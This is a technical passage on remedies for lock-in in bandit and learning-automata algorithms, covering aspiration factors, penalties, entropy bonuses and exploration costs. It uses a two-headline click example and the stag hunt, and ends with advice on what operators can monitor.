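Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, corrects this by making the size of each update depend on how the payoff compares with earlier ones. Each player keeps an aspiration a, which is a slow running average of its payoffs. In every round, it does the following:

1. It picks an action from its current probabilities, or at random with probability λ.
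2. It receives a payoff u and compares it with a.
3. It sets a factor φ. If u is at least a, then φ = u. Otherwise φ is u + ζ(u − a) or a small constant h, whichever is larger.
4. It moves its probabilities a fraction ηφ of the way towards the action it took.
5. It moves a towards u by a much smaller fraction.

The multiplier η stays fixed, but the effective rate ηφ drops sharply after a disappointing payoff.

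The August 2026 revision of the paper tests this on the stag hunt with η = 0.06, h = λ = 0.04 and ζ = 30. If both players are used to B, their aspiration a is about 4. When both happen to choose A, each gets 5 and moves 30% of the way to A. If they are used to A and both happen to choose B, each gets 4, which is below their aspiration of 5, so φ falls to 0.04 and each moves only 0.24% of the way to B. The players now leave B, the worse outcome, much more easily than they leave A.

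Chasparis ran ten simulations at each of several run lengths, with and without noise in the payoffs. With trembles alone, the players rarely both chose A. With the aspiration factor, the share of rounds in which they both chose A approached 100% as the runs got longer. The simulations are better evidence than the method's theory, which relies on the same kind of estimate for single trembles as the 2017 paper. They cover one small game, though the paper also reports tests on sharing work among processors. In other games the method may not favour the best equilibrium, because the outcome depends on how easily players can reach each one.

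Trembles remove permanent lock-in here, and the aspiration factor shortens the time players spend at the worse outcome. Smaller steps would make their choices steadier but would lengthen that time, so Chasparis suggests large steps early on and smaller ones later. Lattimore suggests the opposite order for softmax policy gradient with many actions, where an early accident can decide which action the policy settles on. Players that tremble can undo such accidents later.

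Other adaptive methods are designed to limit regret. *Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (2026) develops adaptive rates for a bandit method that adds random noise to each action's record and picks the action with the best noisy record. Its guarantees hold both when reward distributions stay fixed and when an adversary chooses the rewards. As the Hedge example showed, a guarantee against an adversary does not ensure fast recovery from a change.

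### Penalties after failure

Linear reward-inaction makes no update when a reader does not click. In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès also update after a non-click, lowering the probability of the headline shown by a fraction ηρ. Near x = 0, nearly every reader sees B and half of them do not click, and each non-click raises x slightly. In an endless run of B with ρ = 0.01, x would hover around 1% instead of going to zero. Some reader is therefore sure to see A eventually, so permanent lock-in is impossible at any fixed η.

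A constant penalty also prevents the rule from fully committing to A. The drift is zero at

x* = [Δ − 2ρ(1 − p_B) + √(Δ² + 4ρ²(1 − p_A)(1 − p_B))] / [2Δ(1 − ρ)].

For the two headlines, x* is 75% if ρ = 0.1 and 96% if ρ = 0.01. It is above 50% whenever A is better, so the rule ranks the headlines correctly but keeps showing both. Lamberton and Pagès proved convergence to x* for suitably shrinking learning rates. With a small fixed rate, x would hover around x*.

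The lasting drawback disappears if the penalty also fades. Lamberton and Pagès proved that the rule then always reaches the better action if the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as ρ and the products of the two have an infinite sum. Setting both proportional to 1/√n works without knowing the success rates. A fixed η does not meet the first condition, so a designer who keeps it for adaptability has to keep the penalty too.

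The penalty is weak when the worse action seldom fails. If B succeeds 99% of the time, only one trial in a hundred produces a push towards A. Gadat and colleagues therefore also apply the penalty after some or all successes. They proved that, with the right shrinking rates, the regret after n steps is at most 31.1√(2n) whatever the two success rates are. For 20,000 readers this bound is 6,220 clicks, which is too loose to be useful for the two headlines, because showing B to everyone would lose only 2,000. Their simulations suggest a worst case of about 0.9√n, or 127 clicks. Gadat reports in slides on the same work (*Regret of Narendra Shapiro Bandit Algorithms*, 2015) that some standard bandit methods lose about half as much but need around a hundred times as much computing time.

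### An entropy term

Softmax policy gradient cannot lock in permanently if each action has its own score, as *Small steps no more* proved, so a remedy for it can only shorten lasting lock-in or make it rarer. One option is an entropy bonus with coefficient β, which has had mixed results in language models. Let z be A's score minus B's. The average change in z per reader is then

2ηx(1 − x)(Δ − βz).

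The last term stops z from growing past Δ/β; without it, the scores would grow apart forever. For Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.0257, the limit is 3.9, at which 2% of readers still see B.

With the entropy term, the share of readers who see B depends on the gap, so the term does not guarantee a minimum share. With the same β, the share would be 40% for a gap of 0.01 and less than one in a hundred million for a gap of 0.5. The factor x(1 − x) also multiplies the entropy term, so its effect weakens when x is close to 0. At x = 0.001, the term makes recovery only about 2.8 times as fast, so it works better for preventing lock-in than for reversing it.

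### The price of keeping a worse action

The table gives each rule's average loss on the two headlines at the point where its drift is zero. Random scatter makes the actual losses larger for the first three rules.

| Remedy | Readers who see B | Clicks lost per 20,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward-inaction with a 2% floor | 10.8% | 216 |
| Linear reward-inaction with a penalty of ρ = 0.1 | 25.5% | 509 |
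| Linear reward-inaction with a penalty of ρ = 0.01 | 3.8% | 77 |
| Softmax policy gradient with β = 0.0257 | 2% | 40 |

Without a remedy, one in seven runs of linear reward-inaction loses close to 2,000 clicks, which averages to about 280 per run. Over this horizon, a 2% floor therefore saves few clicks, and a heavy penalty loses more clicks than the lock-in it prevents would.

For softmax policy gradient, the simulations by Baudry and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Keeping the worse action at exactly 2% with a gap of 0.1 loses 0.002 per step, or 40 over 20,000 steps. Each failed run in the simulations lost at least 1,000 over the same period:

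| Learning rate | Failed runs | Average loss from failed runs | Loss from keeping the worse action at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Δ | 3.6% | at least 36 | 40 |
| 5Δ | 15.5% | at least 155 | 40 |

At the lower rate, the loss from exploration is about as large as the smallest loss it could prevent. At the higher rate, exploration is clearly worthwhile. More generally, keeping the worse action at a share m loses mΔT. If a fraction f of runs fail and each loses at least half of ΔT, failures lose at least fΔT/2. If exploration prevented every failure, it would be sure to save more than it loses when m is below f/2. In practice it would only shorten some failures, so this comparison somewhat favours exploration.

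A learning rate well below Δ would also make failures rare, but a designer can set a floor without knowing the gap.

### When to stop exploring

If conditions never change, the learner eventually has enough data to identify the best action, and trying the others after that only reduces its reward. Gadat illustrates this with five actions, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the others 10%. A learner that picks at random on 10% of steps keeps losing an average of 0.064 reward per step even after it has found the best action. If it picks at random on 50% of steps, it finds the best action sooner but then loses an average of 0.32 per step.

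The failures of softmax policy gradient, by contrast, become rarer over time. If the pattern in the simulations continues, the share of failed runs at η = 2Δ halves each time the horizon quadruples, while exploration loses the same amount of reward per step. At η = 5Δ the share falls so slowly that keeping the worse action's probability at 2% loses less reward than softmax policy gradient alone for about 17 million steps.

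A permanent loss can be worth accepting in a changing environment. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* gives the usual advice to use rules with absorbing states where conditions are static and rules without them where conditions change.

The entropy term shows how large the benefit can be. The table adds it to the earlier example of softmax policy gradient, in which the headlines swap their click rates after 20,000 readers:

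| | Clicks lost before the swap | Readers needed to return to even odds | Clicks lost in the next 20,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 35 | 20,000 | 1,965 |
| β = 0.0257 | 82 | 1,600 | 220 |

The entropy term loses 47 clicks during the stable period and gains about 1,745 after the swap, so it is worth including if the chance of such a swap is above roughly 3%. With the term, a longer stable period would hardly change the recovery time, because z cannot rise above 3.9.

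### What an operator can monitor

An operator can track how often the system tries each alternative and how long ago it last did so, to see whether it could detect that an alternative has become better. To estimate a headline's click rate of about 60% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, half the gap between the two headlines, the site needs to show it to about 100 readers. If 2% of readers see that headline, this takes 5,000 readers. At 0.02%, it takes 500,000, and the story will probably be gone before then.

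The operator should count trials separately for different groups of users, because an overall rate of 2% could mean 4% for half of the users and 0% for the rest. Recording how much the system changes after a trial also helps, because a system can try an alternative regularly and still learn almost nothing from it. Under the aspiration rule, for example, a disappointing trial changes the probabilities by at most 0.24%.

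Even detailed counts miss some kinds of lock-in. In Young and Sutton's example with two paths, frequent trials of the better path did not help, because different situations shared the same estimates. Counts also cover only the options the system already considers, so they leave out a video that never reaches a recommender's ranking stage.

Several learners can also lock each other in, even when every trial gives accurate results. In the stag hunt, two players who both play B get 4 each, and one who tries A alone gets 1. Both players would correctly learn that switching alone is a mistake, but neither would learn that they would each get 5 if they switched together. An operator who controls both could discover this by switching them at the same time.
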